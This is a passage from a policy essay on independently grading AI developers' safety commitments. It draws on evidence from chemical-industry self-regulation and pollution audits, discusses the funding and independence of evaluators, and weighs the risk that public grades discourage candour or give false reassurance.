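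When judgement is unavoidable, a second reviewer with the same access would help. It would also help to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, as METR tried to do in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Apollo Research secured a related right at OpenAI to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

### What monitoring changed in the chemical industry

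The chemical industry made voluntary promises long before AI developers did. In 1988, four years after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the main US chemical industry association adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. In its early years, the programme didn't require outsiders to check members' progress.

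Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, published in 2000. They compared members with other chemical companies, using emissions data that US law requires factories to report. Members didn't improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

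Later work complicates that conclusion. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger studied plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that participation in Responsible Care raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a separate study they found that it reduced accidents by more than half, possibly because a chemical accident is hard to hide and embarrasses the whole industry, whereas a gradual rise in emissions attracts less attention. A single grade for Responsible Care would have hidden this difference, which is a good reason to grade each of an AI company's promises separately.

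In the 2000s the association began requiring outside auditors to certify each member's management system, meaning its procedures for finding and correcting problems. A plant can have a well-run system and still pollute heavily, so a certificate is closer to a compliance review than to a measurement of harm. The White House Accord's test of whether controls are "operating as intended" has the same limit.

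An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides clearer evidence of what outside checking can change. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. In a trial that Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their emissions. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment method alone contributed. It also took place under a regulator that could punish polluters, while reviewers of AI companies mostly work without such a regulator.

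The result still bears on Anthropic's new arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. An evaluator with that much at stake in the partnership may hesitate to publish a grade that could end it. Several developers could fix this without waiting for a government by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the reviewers.

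King and Lenox also had data that no grader of AI companies has. The law required every large chemical plant to report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the programme, so the researchers could compare members' promises with their emissions. AI has no comparable public record of harm or near misses. California will publish anonymised totals of incident reports from 2027, but nobody will be able to match them to a company's promises.

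### Whether grading would make things worse

A company that expects a public grade may promise less. It can avoid a bad grade by making vague commitments or none, and a short list of easy promises would give it a high verified share in the range calculation. Grading also penalises companies that disclose their failures. Anthropic disclosed its own late tests and disabled filters, and either could earn it a "contradicted", while a competitor that kept quiet about similar failures would have only blanks.

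The objection is partly right, but companies were already retreating from their promises without an official grader, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. A grader can also make retreats easier to see by checking every company against the same list of actions. It would mark a developer that never promised to restrict access to its model weights as "declined", and one that dropped the promise as "withdrawn". The first developer could fairly object that it never agreed to the list, but readers would learn that from the label "declined".

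A company that discloses a broken promise is graded as contradicting it, while a company that discloses nothing may only get a blank. This penalty for candour is hard to remove. The grader could record who disclosed each failure and show the number of blanks as prominently as the number of contradictions. A company with one contradicted promise and two blanks may deserve more trust than one with ten blanks, but a newspaper would probably still lead with the contradiction.

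Grades can also reassure people who ought to be worried. PwC's favourable opinions on Facebook did this, and members of Responsible Care could advertise their membership even though their plants did no better than others. Wang and colleagues say the commitments themselves can give the illusion that a company is taking significant action when it has changed nothing. A verified grade could strengthen that illusion. OpenAI could truthfully say that outsiders had verified three of its commitments in the sample table, and few people would ask whether those were the important ones.

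A misleading grade is a more serious problem than a missing promise, because it can stop people from looking further, while a missing promise is at least visible. The grader can reduce this problem by not publishing an overall score and by basing the implementation grade only on whether the company did what it promised, not on whether the promise was adequate. For example, the entry for a framework could include a note that nobody has judged whether following it would be safe enough.

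Some evidence suggests that scoring companies helps despite these problems. Ranking Digital Rights has scored technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kogen, who reviewed the project's internal documents and interviewed people including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. Kogen found that the scores gave campaigners clear, newsworthy information they could use in different ways. This benefit is more modest than making companies safer, and it depends on campaigners understanding what each grade covers.
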